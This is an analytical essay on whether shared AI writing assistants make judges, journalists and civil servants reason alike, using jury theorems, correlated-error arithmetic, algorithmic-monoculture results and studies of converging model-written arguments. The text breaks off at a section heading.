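# Do shared AI writing assistants make judges, journalists and officials reason alike?

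## What independent checks do and how writing assistants could link them

A writing assistant is a tool that suggests, drafts, summarizes or edits text. It is built on a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Judges, journalists and civil servants all use such tools now, and few companies make the underlying models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. The three professions work in institutions that are partly meant to catch one another's mistakes and abuses. If their members draft with the same few models, they may come to reason alike, even though a person still signs every text.

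### Why several bodies judge the same act

When a minister issues an order, the ministry's lawyers advise on whether it is lawful, newspapers argue over whether it is wise, and a court can strike it down. Three judgments take more work than one, and the extra work is useful only if a later body sometimes sees what an earlier one missed. An independent check is an institution, such as a court or a newspaper, that can detect or stop another institution's abuse because it forms its own judgment. The civil service is a weaker check because officials work for the minister, but a government lawyer can still tell the minister that an order is unlawful.

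James Madison gave the classic statement of the idea in *Federalist, no. 51* (1788), where he defended the draft US constitution and wrote that each department of government "should have a will of its own". In *Or of the Press* (1975), US Supreme Court justice Potter Stewart extended the idea to newspapers, describing the free-press guarantee as meant to create "a fourth institution outside the Government", a further check on the three official branches. *The Judicial Legacy of "Or of the Press"* (*Journalism History*, 2019) quotes this passage.

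Madison argued that members of one department should have little say in choosing the members of another and should not depend on them for their salaries, and that rival ambitions would give each department a motive to resist the others. A shared writing assistant doesn't change any of these safeguards. But a judge with secure tenure and every wish to hold ministers to the law could still overlook a flaw because a research summary left it out, and the ministry's lawyer could have overlooked it for the same reason. Both would depend on the same source of ideas, a kind of dependence Madison had no reason to worry about.

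A recent English case illustrates the value of a separate source of information. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham decided, on the recommendation of the local police, to bar fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. The parliamentary Home Affairs Committee's report *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that the police case contained false claims about earlier disorder in Amsterdam, some of them from a query to Microsoft's assistant Copilot. The police papers also mentioned a match against West Ham that never took place. The advisory group did not press the police on the evidence. Dutch police, who had their own knowledge of the events, contradicted the account, the *Sunday Times* reported the dispute, and an inspectorate and the committee then investigated. Nothing in the report suggests that the advisory group itself used an assistant.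 It deferred to the police, and checks failed in this way long before AI assistants existed.

### How a language model writes, and why its answers narrow

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software randomly draws one according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), written for judges in England and Wales, describes the output as the combination of words the model predicts to be most likely, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer. Because the draw is random, the same question does not produce the same words each time, as Sir Colin Birss, the head of the Chancery Division of the High Court, told lawyers in a speech, *Legal professional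 privilege in the Age of AI* (2026). But answers with different wording can have the same content, and further training makes that more likely.

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it to imitate example answers and then usually train it on preferences. People or other models compare pairs of answers, and the training makes the preferred kind more likely. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that the usual methods turn a modest majority preference into near-unanimity. Suppose the model is initially equally likely to use either of two synonyms, and 60 percent of raters prefer one of them. The standard statistical model of preferences converts that split into a score difference of log(0.6/0.4). Training then maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds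 of the preferred word are (0.6/0.4)^(1/β). With β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' 60:40 split. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the odds are about 58 to 1, and the model uses the preferred word 98 percent of the time.

Training before the preference stage can also make a model's answers less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. The researchers had 13 versions answer prompts from 15 tasks, 16 times per prompt, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The fully trained version that reasons step by step kept 38 percent of the original model's variety, and the version trained to follow instructions directly kept 34 percent. The step-by-step model lost most of its variety before any preference training, while it was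 being trained to imitate examples written by only two other models.

The answers became less varied in meaning, but their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more so, and a reader comparing two answers could easily take them for independent work. Some of the narrowing is welcome, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gives fewer different wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone, only 38 percent of the loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, compared with 83 percent on a test of following instructions.

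Narrowing is not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some data, produce more varied answers than the human texts they should match, and that suitable training can correct both too much and too little variety. However, *The One-Word Census* (2026) reports that answers converge across 105 models, so two writers who choose different vendors may still get similar help.

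### What professionals ask of an assistant

How much this matters depends on the task. An assistant used for research influences which points the writer sees. One that summarizes a case file picks out the facts that seem important. One that writes a first draft also supplies a framing and an order of argument. Autocomplete suggests only the next few words, but it does so all day. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that models asked only to edit human essays changed the argument as well as the style, so even editing carries a risk, although the writer has already done the thinking. Delegation goes further than all of these, because the writer asks the assistant to supply the reasoning or the decision rather than to word a decision already made.

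The judges' guidance is concerned with accuracy. It lists summarizing text as a potentially useful task and advises against legal research and legal analysis. Guidance meant to protect independence might sort these tasks differently, because an accurate summary can still omit the fact that should have decided a case, and can omit it for everyone who asks. The existing guidance does guard against this by requiring judges to always read the underlying documents. Birss uses Copilot later in the process. He gives it a finished judgment, asks it to find internal inconsistencies, and does not always accept its suggestions. Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026) reports that Birss hinted that having the software write rulings from scratch would go too far.

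Judges, officials and journalists have some of the same AI tools. All judges in England and Wales have access to a secure version of Copilot and a shared library of prompts for it. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) describes a three-month trial in late 2024 in which 20,000 government employees used Microsoft's product. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft Copilot AI saves civil service hours of admin work* lists drafting documents and preparing reports among the tasks. Newsrooms vary more in the tools they use. Microsoft presents the *USA Today* newsroom as a Copilot customer, whereas *The Guardian* has approved Google's Gemini for all its staff, according to the media-services firm ResponseSource. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026), in *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, report that the BBC confines AI to tasks such as summaries, editing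 and translation, and requires human review. Access is a poor guide to how much people use these tools, but Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, expects AI to enter every aspect of the work of lawyers and judges (*Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, 2026).

### The protest order, and three things that can become alike

Suppose a minister makes an order allowing the police to reroute or shorten any march likely to disrupt a town centre. A ministry lawyer drafts the case for the order, and a newspaper editor writes an editorial about it. A civil liberties group then challenges the order in court, and a judge rules on it. The lawyer, the editor and the judge each use an AI writing assistant.

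Homogenization means that different people's texts or views become more alike. Shared writing assistants could have this effect on style, argument or conclusions. For example, a newspaper editorial might condemn a government order and a court ruling might uphold it, both in the same smooth, evenly paced prose. In that case only the style has converged, and the public has lost little beyond some pleasure in reading.

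Or the lawyer might defend the order and the editor attack it, while both treat it as a question of balancing public safety against free expression. Their conclusions are opposed and their wording may be very different, but they share a framing, a choice of which facts, questions and values to treat as central. People can also reach the same conclusion through different arguments. The editor might oppose the order because marches are good for democracy, and the judge might strike it down because Parliament never gave the minister the power to make it.

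The argument from legal power is taken from a real case. Police may impose conditions on a protest once it reaches the threshold of "serious disruption", and in 2023 the Home Secretary made regulations defining that as anything "more than minor". In *Liberty v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the Court of Appeal held the regulations unlawful because Parliament had not granted the power to define "serious" outside its natural meaning. The High Court had already quashed them for that reason and because the government had consulted the police without also consulting people who could speak for protesters. The Court of Appeal rejected the consultation argument, so the two courts reached the same result for partly different reasons.

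For the invented order, the troubling outcome is that all three assistants offer the balancing frame and nobody asks whether the minister had the power at all. This could happen even if each text were competent and the three disagreed strongly. Testing would be needed to show whether current models miss the question of legal power, and a good one might well raise it at once.

Studies of homogenization do not always keep these levels apart. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026), for instance, counts similarity in claims, themes, examples and phrasing alike. Yet results can differ between levels. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which AI rewriting made the style more uniform while the core content stayed the same. Such a finding is little evidence of whether a judge and a ministry lawyer will overlook the same objection.

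It also matters whether people become more alike within a profession or across professions. Convergence within a profession is often deliberate. Courts follow precedent, newspapers use style books, and the BBC has successfully tested a language model that puts copy from 150 local democracy reporters into BBC style. Litigants have reason to want judges to treat like cases alike. Even this convergence has drawbacks, since an appeal is less useful if the higher court reasons from the same summary as the lower one, and a reader who buys a second newspaper wants a second view. But judges could grow more alike and remain just as likely to rule against the government. It is convergence across professions that would weaken the checks that courts, press and officials exercise on one another.

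### The general worry, and the chain of claims behind it

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (March 2026) give the fullest general statement of the worry in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, an opinion article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that shared models are making people more alike in language, perspective and reasoning. In their account, models favor whatever is frequent in the training text, which over-represents wealthy, Western, English-speaking populations, and later training strengthens this tendency. Users then accept suggestions that seem good enough, their texts enter the training data for the next generation of models, and the process repeats.

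They contrast this with schools, books and search engines, which also spread uniform ideas but leave people to absorb and adapt them, whereas a language model can supply finished reasoning. People who avoid the tools may be affected too. A judge who never uses an assistant, for example, still reads submissions from lawyers who do. In Grimmett's university news report, *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, Sourati also describes a pressure to conform once everyone nearby writes in a certain way.

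Sourati and colleagues concede that diversity makes coordination and coherence harder, and that nobody has yet followed heavy users over the long term. The experiments they cite mostly involve essays, stories, survey answers and creative tasks. They are writing about people in general, and the claim that similar essays lead to failing institutions needs separate evidence. *Epistemic Subordination* (2026) addresses part of that claim in legal terms, arguing that free-speech rights protect the speaker but not the variety of frameworks people speak from. It too argues about what could happen and does not measure any effect.

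Applied to courts, newspapers and ministries, the worry is a chain of five claims:

1. Language models give similar answers to the same question.
2. People who write with an assistant carry those answers into their own texts.
3. Their views follow their texts.
4. Judges, journalists and officials use assistants deeply enough for this to affect their work.
5. Separate checks then miss the same things.

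Each claim could be true and the next one false. Models may agree while writers discard what they offer, and an assistant's framing may change the views of people in an experiment but not those of a judge who has heard two opposing barristers for three days. But an assistant can affect a ruling without changing the judge's views. If the judge in the protest case signs a ruling that adopts the assistant's framing, it binds the parties whatever the judge privately thinks. Changed views matter more later, when the same judge writes without help.

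The claim about shared misses is the most demanding, because agreement by itself is harmless, as when three bodies all approve a lawful order. The danger is correlated error, which means that two people or bodies judging the same question are wrong on the same cases more often than they would be by chance. Even a moderate amount of it removes much of the benefit of an extra check. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) says that agreement among AI agents may be little independent evidence if they share a model. This applies to human professionals only to the extent that they let the model judge for them.

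The checks were not fully independent before AI writing assistants either. Judges and government lawyers attend the same law schools, and newspapers print the same news agency copy, so the relevant measure is how much an assistant adds to this overlap. An assistant may also add scrutiny. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that for many government decisions the alternative to AI oversight is no review at all, and a reviewer who shares some of the ministry's blind spots can still catch errors outside them.

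## What theory says about checks that share a source of error

The last claim in the chain, that separate checks come to miss the same things, is partly mathematical. Mathematicians have studied it since the eighteenth century, mostly for juries and committees that vote. Their results have to be applied carefully here, because courts, newspapers and ministries never vote together, and a shared source of error can hurt them much more than it hurts a committee.

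### Condorcet's jury theorem and what it assumes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed how fallible people can form a reliable group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The members are also independent, meaning that one member's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. The probability that the majority is right then rises toward 1 as the group grows (keeping the number odd, to avoid ties). If each member is right 80 percent of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time, a majority of five 94.2 percent and a majority of eleven 98.8 percent.

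People who never meet and vote in secret cannot sway one another, but their votes can still be correlated, and so not independent, because the same things influenced all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even the heat of the room among these common causes. If a witness lies convincingly, everyone who heard the testimony is more likely to be wrong. A writing assistant that a judge, an editor and a ministry lawyer all use would also be a common cause.

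Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, pointed out that jurors see only a body of evidence, so the truth about guilt or innocence affects their votes only through that evidence. Adding jurors helps the group interpret the evidence well, but it doesn't help when the evidence itself is misleading. The same limit would apply to any number of people who read the same AI-written summary of a case file instead of the file itself.

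Ladha showed in 1992 that Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups still holds when votes are somewhat correlated, provided the average correlation is low enough. In a model that Boland, Proschan and Tong published in 1989, each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges alone. Karge (2026) shows in *Bridging Dependence* that if the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is π². This model fits a writing assistant quite well, since users follow it on some questions and ignore it on others.

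Correlated errors do not always limit how accurate a group can become. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that the majority of a very large group errs exactly as often as shared circumstances make its members more likely to be wrong than right. If a common cause makes every member slightly less accurate, but still better than a coin toss, the group only needs more members to reach the same accuracy. A common cause that misleads most members on particular cases is more dangerous, because adding members does not correct those errors.

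### Three checks on one order

Suppose an unlawful order survives only if the ministry's lawyer, the newspaper and the court all miss the flaw. This simplifies a great deal, since a newspaper cannot strike an order down, but it reflects why several checks are useful, which is that one working check may be enough. Suppose also that each misses the flaw 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 percent of cases.

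Now suppose that all three share a single judgment with probability 0.3, perhaps because they adopted the same assistant's analysis, and otherwise judge independently. The shared judgment is also wrong 20 percent of the time. All three then miss the abuse in 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.008 = 6.6 percent of cases, about eight times as often as before. Two fully independent checks would miss only 4 percent, so this much sharing raises the miss rate more than abolishing one of the three institutions would. Adding institutions would not help much, because even a hundred checks linked this way would all fail together in 6 percent of cases.

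An auditor who examined the court's rulings, the newspaper's editorials and the ministry's advice separately would miss the link, because each check still errs 20 percent of the time. Detecting it requires comparing their errors on the same cases. To bring the chance that all three err together back to 0.8 percent, each would have to cut its error rate from 20 percent to about 2.7 percent, which solves 0.3e + 0.7e³ = 0.008, where e is the error rate.

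A shared source of error does far less harm to a committee of three that decides by majority vote, whose accuracy falls from 89.6 percent to 86.7 percent. Two errors are enough to make the majority wrong, and that was already fairly common without sharing. All three checks failed only when three separate mistakes coincided, whereas one shared error can make them all fail. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise treats a voting rule's protection as depending on both its threshold and how the errors are related. Most jury theorems concern majorities, so they tend to understate the harm of sharing for institutions that are supposed to catch what the others missed.

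The 0.3 is illustrative, and it is pessimistic to assume that all three institutions rely on the assistant in the same cases. In the opinion-leader model, each would copy the assistant in 30 percent of cases, independently of the others. All three then miss the abuse 1.9 percent of the time, which is still more than double the original rate. The actual rate would depend on whether people in the three institutions turn to the assistant in the same cases. They might, for instance when an order is long and technical and the deadline is close.

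| Arrangement | Each check errs | All three miss an abuse | A majority of three is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 20% | 0.8% | 89.6% |
| All share one judgment in 30% of cases | 20% | 6.6% | 86.7% |
| Each separately copies one assistant in 30% of cases | 20% | 1.9% | 87.5% |
| Better assistant, one shared judgment in 30% of cases | 10% | 3.1% | 95.0% |

In the bottom row, the assistant halves everyone's error rate, and the accuracy of a committee that votes rises from 89.6 to 95.0 percent. But all three checks miss an abuse together almost four times as often as they did when they were less accurate but independent.

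### When agreement is evidence

When the ministry's lawyers, the press and the court all accept an order, a citizen has some reason to think it lawful. The strength of that reason depends on how independently they judged it. Suppose that half of all orders are unlawful, and that each check misjudges 20 percent of lawful orders and 20 percent of unlawful ones. If the checks are independent, the odds that a unanimously approved order is lawful are 64 to 1. If all three share a single judgment in 30 percent of cases and judge independently in the rest, the odds drop to about 9 to 1. That is still better than the 4 to 1 that approval by one check would give. But the three now agree in 66 percent of cases instead of 52, so the public sees more consensus even though it should trust that consensus less.

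Further agreement can even lower confidence. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, calculated this effect for police identity parades. They used error rates from experiments with witnesses and added a 1 percent chance that the parade was biased, in which case each witness would pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. Starting from even odds of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses could bring the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one parade in 10,000 was biased, ten unanimous witnesses were weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant if all its judges had condemned him.

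The linked checks behave the same way. Three approvals make it 90 percent likely that the order is lawful, but ten unanimous approvals make it only 84 percent likely. Ten people who judge separately and are each wrong 20 percent of the time would seldom all agree, so unanimity among ten suggests that they all adopted one judgment. A shared judgment is right 80 percent of the time, however many people adopt it.

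An observer cannot tell from the verdicts alone whether a particular unanimous panel is right, but a long record of verdicts can reveal a shared source of error. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculated how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. If a real panel disagrees less than this, after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability, that is evidence of dependence. In the three-check example, the checks should disagree in 48 percent of cases if they are independent and in 34 percent if they share a source of error. The effect can be large among AI judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that agreement among ten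 models provides about as much evidence as agreement among three and a half independent judges.

Agreement is good evidence when at least one of the parties would probably have objected if the answer were wrong. If the judge has read the statute and the editor has interviewed the people who organize marches, their agreement is strong evidence, because each had a separate chance to notice an error. The Dutch police had such a chance in the Birmingham football case. If the judge and the editor have both read the same summary, their agreement mostly reflects how good the summary is. If it is excellent, they are probably right, but a third reader of the summary adds very little evidence.

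### How a better shared tool can leave everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, explain how institutions can adopt a tool that weakens them jointly without any of them making a mistake. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or on very similar ones. In the paper's example, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Nobody can directly observe how valuable each candidate would be, so each firm works from an imperfect ranking, produced either by its own human evaluator or by a more accurate algorithm. The human evaluators' errors are independent, but two firms that use the algorithm receive the same ranking. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

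If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second must take the algorithm's second choice. If it had used its own evaluator instead, that evaluator's first choice would often still have been available. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem requires two conditions. First, when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top candidate must be worth more on average than its runner-up. Second, the later firm must do better when its rival used a less accurate ranking, because such a rival more often leaves a good candidate behind.

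The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the human evaluators and improves it gradually. At some point, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or its own evaluator, averaging over the chances of choosing first and second. But a firm using its own evaluator would do better if its rival also used a human. Its result would be the same when it chooses first and better when it chooses second, by the condition about weaker rivals. So two firms using the algorithm would both gain by returning to their own evaluators. If the algorithm then improves very slightly, each firm strictly prefers it whatever the other does, but both would still be better off without it.

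The losses in their examples are small. With three candidates and one standard kind of random error, the firms lose about 4 percent of the total value. In an example with three firms, each firm's expected gain from hiring falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. Under another common ranking model, sharing the algorithm makes no difference, and in one case with 15 candidates it helps. The harm disappears once the algorithm is much better than the humans. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a general limit on the loss. When candidates' values are never negative, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms achieve when each follows its own interest. This limit requires, roughly, that a ranking is more likely to order any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source of advice badly violates this condition, the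 loss has no upper bound. A systematic blind spot, such as a habit of overlooking the question of legal power, is a failure of roughly this kind.

This doesn't apply directly to courts and newspapers, because the firms compete for the same candidates and one firm's hire is lost to the other, whereas a court can examine an order that a newspaper has already examined. But the incentive to adopt a shared tool carries over. In the bottom row of the table, every institution that measures its own work finds that its errors have halved, and it would be strange for a court to refuse such a tool. The harm appears only in cases where all three institutions fail, and no single institution has the job of counting those.

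### A model of shared and personalized assistants

Kleinberg and Raghavan leave the users of the algorithm unchanged. A writing assistant may also change how its users write, and developers may train later versions on what those users publish. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this loop for style alone. They represent a writer's style as a set of probabilities over linguistic features, such as word choices and types of sentence. Writer i has a current style pᵢ and a preferred style rᵢ, and the assistant has a style q. With each use, the writer's style changes as follows:

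pᵢ(new) = (1 − αᵢ) pᵢ + αᵢ [(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q]

In words, the writer keeps part of the old style and moves the rest toward a blend of personal preference and the assistant's style. The number αᵢ sets the speed of change, and λᵢ sets how strongly the writer conforms. If the developer also retrains the assistant on its users' texts, a second equation applies, in which β is the share of its old style that the assistant keeps:

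q(new) = β q + (1 − β) × (weighted average of all writers' new styles)

With a fixed assistant, each writer settles at (1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q, where rᵢ is the writer's own preference, q is the assistant's style and λᵢ is how far the writer conforms to it. If everyone conforms to the same degree λ, the difference between any two writers shrinks to (1 − λ) times the difference between their preferences, so a fifth of it remains at λ = 0.8. Retraining a shared assistant on its users' texts changes the style they gather around, but doesn't bring them closer together if all conform equally. Diversity therefore survives a shared assistant unless writers all have the same preferences or conform completely.

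A personalized assistant learns partly from its own user. Let ρ be the share of its new training text that comes from that user, with the rest from everyone. Two writers then keep (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of their original difference. At λ = 0.8, 20 percent of the difference survives with a shared assistant (ρ = 0), 43 percent at ρ = 2/3, and all of it at ρ = 1. In Thejaswi and colleagues' simulations of 100 writers, the final measure of diversity was three times as high with fully personal feedback as with none.

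In the model, writers then choose how much to conform. They gain b from being easy to read by the common standard, lose c by departing from their own style, and gain θ from standing out. When a writer conforms, everyone else has one less distinctive colleague to contrast with, a loss the writer has no reason to consider. If all writers are alike and b is greater than θ, each chooses a degree of conformity λ = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c). With b = 2 and c = θ = 1, everyone conforms halfway and diversity falls to a quarter of its best level, although the group would be best off if nobody conformed. If θ is zero, nobody values distinctiveness and conforming is simply useful standardization. The formulas assume that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's, and the parameters are not based on data from real writers.

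For courts and newspapers, the model's larger limitation is that it covers wording but not reasoning. A personalized assistant could learn to write exactly like a particular judge and still offer her the same balance between safety and free expression that it offers the newspaper editor. Personalization would then make the problem harder to spot, because the two texts would look like independent work.

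### The case for sharing a tool

The calculations so far treat differences between judges as an asset, but those differences are often unjust to the people who appear before them. Two asylum seekers with the same history could go before different judges in the same building, and one could be granted protection while the other is refused. The applicant who lost isn't helped by the fact that the judges' errors were uncorrelated. The law is supposed to treat like cases alike, and it fails to do so when the outcome depends on which judge was free that morning, even if both judges are able and conscientious. Some people in Canada already want judges to standardize their written reasons.

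Variation of this kind does not protect anyone from the government either. Most cases at first instance have a single judge, and a colleague who would have decided differently has no power to change the ruling. If judges err in 20 percent of cases, a thousand cases will contain 200 wrong decisions on average, whether or not the errors are correlated. Correlated errors may be easier to correct. If the judges all misread the same provision, an appeal court can settle the point in one ruling, and the developer of a shared tool can fix it for everyone at once. Scattered errors need separate appeals, which many losing parties cannot afford.

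But conflicting rulings are also a warning. A higher court often learns that a question is hard because lower courts have answered it differently. If every judge relies on an assistant that overlooks the question of legal power, no conflicting ruling will draw attention to it. I think this weakens the argument from consistency but doesn't defeat it, because a court can look for systematic errors in other ways, such as having some judges decide a sample of cases unaided.

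People may also share errors before they use an assistant, for instance because they went to the same law schools. Suppose the three checks already share a judgment in 30 percent of cases and together miss 6.6 percent of abuses. An assistant then halves their individual error rate to 10 percent but raises the sharing to 50 percent. Together they now miss 5.1 percent, and they would still miss fewer than before as long as the sharing stayed below about 65 percent. An assistant with the same accuracy can therefore make the checks much worse or somewhat better, depending on how independent they were beforehand.

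In jury theory, jurors who talk to one another become less independent because each learns what the others know. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, deliberation still usually improves their judgments, although it can also spread misleading evidence or start a cascade of opinion. A good AI assistant might likewise improve judgments by reminding everyone of a point that lawyers with their training tend to forget.

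Much of this argument concerns consistency within one profession. Treating like cases alike may require judges to work from the same materials, but it gives the ministry's lawyers no reason to use the judges' assistant. A country could in principle give its courts one tool and its ministries another. How independent that would make them depends on how often the models make the same errors. For example, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on questions of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.

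### Institutions that need fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader argument about AI and institutions that does not depend on shared errors. It holds that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. People influence them openly through voting and consumer choice. States also need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which restrains even governments that hold no elections. Officials use discretion when they apply a rule, and police officers can refuse an order. If AI systems take over such work, this restraint weakens, even if each system does what its operator asks. The paper compares the result to states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

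Kulveit and colleagues also answer the objection that institutions would restrain one another. Influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, as when the tobacco industry used its money to sway policy and culture. Using one institution to restrain another can also shift the burden. If the state supports people who have lost their work to AI, they depend more on the state, which depends less on them. And the same incentives to replace people act on every institution at once. They warn that the danger is greatest if institutions drift from human interests "in a correlated way".

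That phrase comes close to describing correlated error, but their argument is about replacing people. It leaves open whether a shared tool would make a court and a newspaper miss the same abuse while humans still hold every post. The closest case they describe is a future in which politicians formally decide but ask AI systems which laws to pass and what the law is. Evidence for their argument is not automatically evidence for the three-check calculation, because their argument would hold even if every institution used a different AI system, and the calculation works even if nobody loses a job. Their case also rests on historical comparisons and a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption.

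Human officials do provide one protection the calculation leaves out. A government lawyer who relied on an AI assistant for the whole analysis of an order can still find the order repugnant and refuse to defend it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this refusal matters only while the ministry needs the lawyer.

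## What language models write when given the same question

The three-check calculation assumed that an assistant sometimes gives the judge, the editor and the ministry's lawyer the same analysis. Researchers can test that assumption without human users by asking several models the same question and comparing the answers. The most useful tests also include answers from people, because any two answers to the same question have something in common.

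### One debate question, five models

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with opinion essays. *The New York Times* used to run a page called Room for Debate, where several invited writers each answered the same question in about 350 words. The researchers collected 1,039 essays from 195 of these debates, and 448 replies of about 1,150 words each from 61 forums in the magazine *Boston Review*. They left out questions whose answers change quickly with events. Then they had five models from different companies write on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7, all current in the first half of 2026.

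The models wrote 23,381 essays under three conditions. In the plain condition, a model received only the debate question. In the "diversified" condition, the researchers asked it for a set of essays, as many as the human writers had produced, with arguments as different as possible. In the "position-guided" condition, it received an anonymous sketch of one human writer's main argument, background and tone, and wrote an essay from that person's perspective.

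Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and the supporting reasons from every essay and identified which ones substantially overlapped. On 100 test pairs, it agreed with each of two human annotators 93 percent of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 90 percent of the time.

An argument is unique if it overlaps with no other argument in its group. Large groups offer more chances of an overlap, so Kim and colleagues compare samples of equal size, usually five. Suppose an argument overlaps with d others in a group of n. The chance that none of those d appears among the other four arguments in a random sample of five is

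C(n − 1 − d, 4) / C(n − 1, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The group's unique rate is the average of this chance over all its arguments. In a group of nine writers, for example, an argument that one other writer shares scores C(7, 4) / C(8, 4) = 35/70, or one half. For the plain condition, the researchers picked one representative main argument per model. The sample of five is then the whole group, and an argument scores only if no other model made it.

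In the *New York Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. Kim and colleagues use the term "argument collapse" for this tendency of different language models to return to the same few arguments where human writers make many.

| Unique rate within a debate | Human writers | Models given only the question |
|---|---|---|
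| Main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Reasons for a shared main argument, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Reasons for a shared main argument, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models argued that people should keep up the hygiene that prevents disease but give up the pursuit of total sterility, which they blamed on social anxiety and marketing. Two of the nine human writers agreed. Another wanted more hand-washing to save lives. One traced the obsession to nineteenth-century social change and to advertisers who exploited it, and one pointed out that standards of hygiene differ between cultures. Another wrote about religious purification as a search for the sacred, and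 another argued that the rigid control of suburban life is futile because peace comes from accepting mess.

Taken alone, the models' answer to the cleanliness question is sensible, as their answers usually are. In the *New York Times* debates, 77 percent of the models' main arguments in the plain condition overlapped with something a human writer had argued. On questions with two clear sides, 63.4 percent of the models' essays took a strong stance, compared with 76.1 percent of the human essays.

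The gap between 65.3 and 3.4 percent is probably larger than it would be in a court or a ministry. Editors who organize a debate invite people they expect to disagree. Nine judges trained in the same legal system would overlap more than those nine essayists did, so an assistant would have less variety to remove. Picking one representative argument per model also hides any rarer arguments the model produced. The models may also have seen some of the older debates in training. The six recent forums in the table partly address this, because they appeared after at least one model's training data ended. The gap was smaller in those forums but still large. Kim and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to legal reasoning.

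### Reasons for a position already taken

A judge or government lawyer often knows the conclusion before opening the assistant and wants help with the reasons. Kim and colleagues compared supporting reasons in 16 of the *New York Times* debates, where at least three human writers and all five models had defended the same main argument. Of the supporting reasons the human writers gave, 41.0 percent were unique, compared with 9.1 percent of those the models gave.

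Telling the models about the writer made their reasons only a little more varied. When all five models wrote on behalf of the same person, 6.8 percent of their reasons were unique, so switching to another company's model barely changed the reasons. When one model wrote on behalf of different people who shared a main argument, an average of 18.4 percent were unique, less than half the human rate. This fits the earlier worry that personalizing an assistant would change its style more than its reasoning.

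The human essays were also more specific. One essayist who wanted better flood protection cited Hurricane Sandy, and another who wanted safer streets asked for bicycle lanes physically separated from cars. The models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, or recommended independent institutions. Kim and colleagues note that such general claims are hard to prove false. They are also easy to reuse from case to case, although a ruling may depend on one unusual fact in the case.

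### Asking for variety

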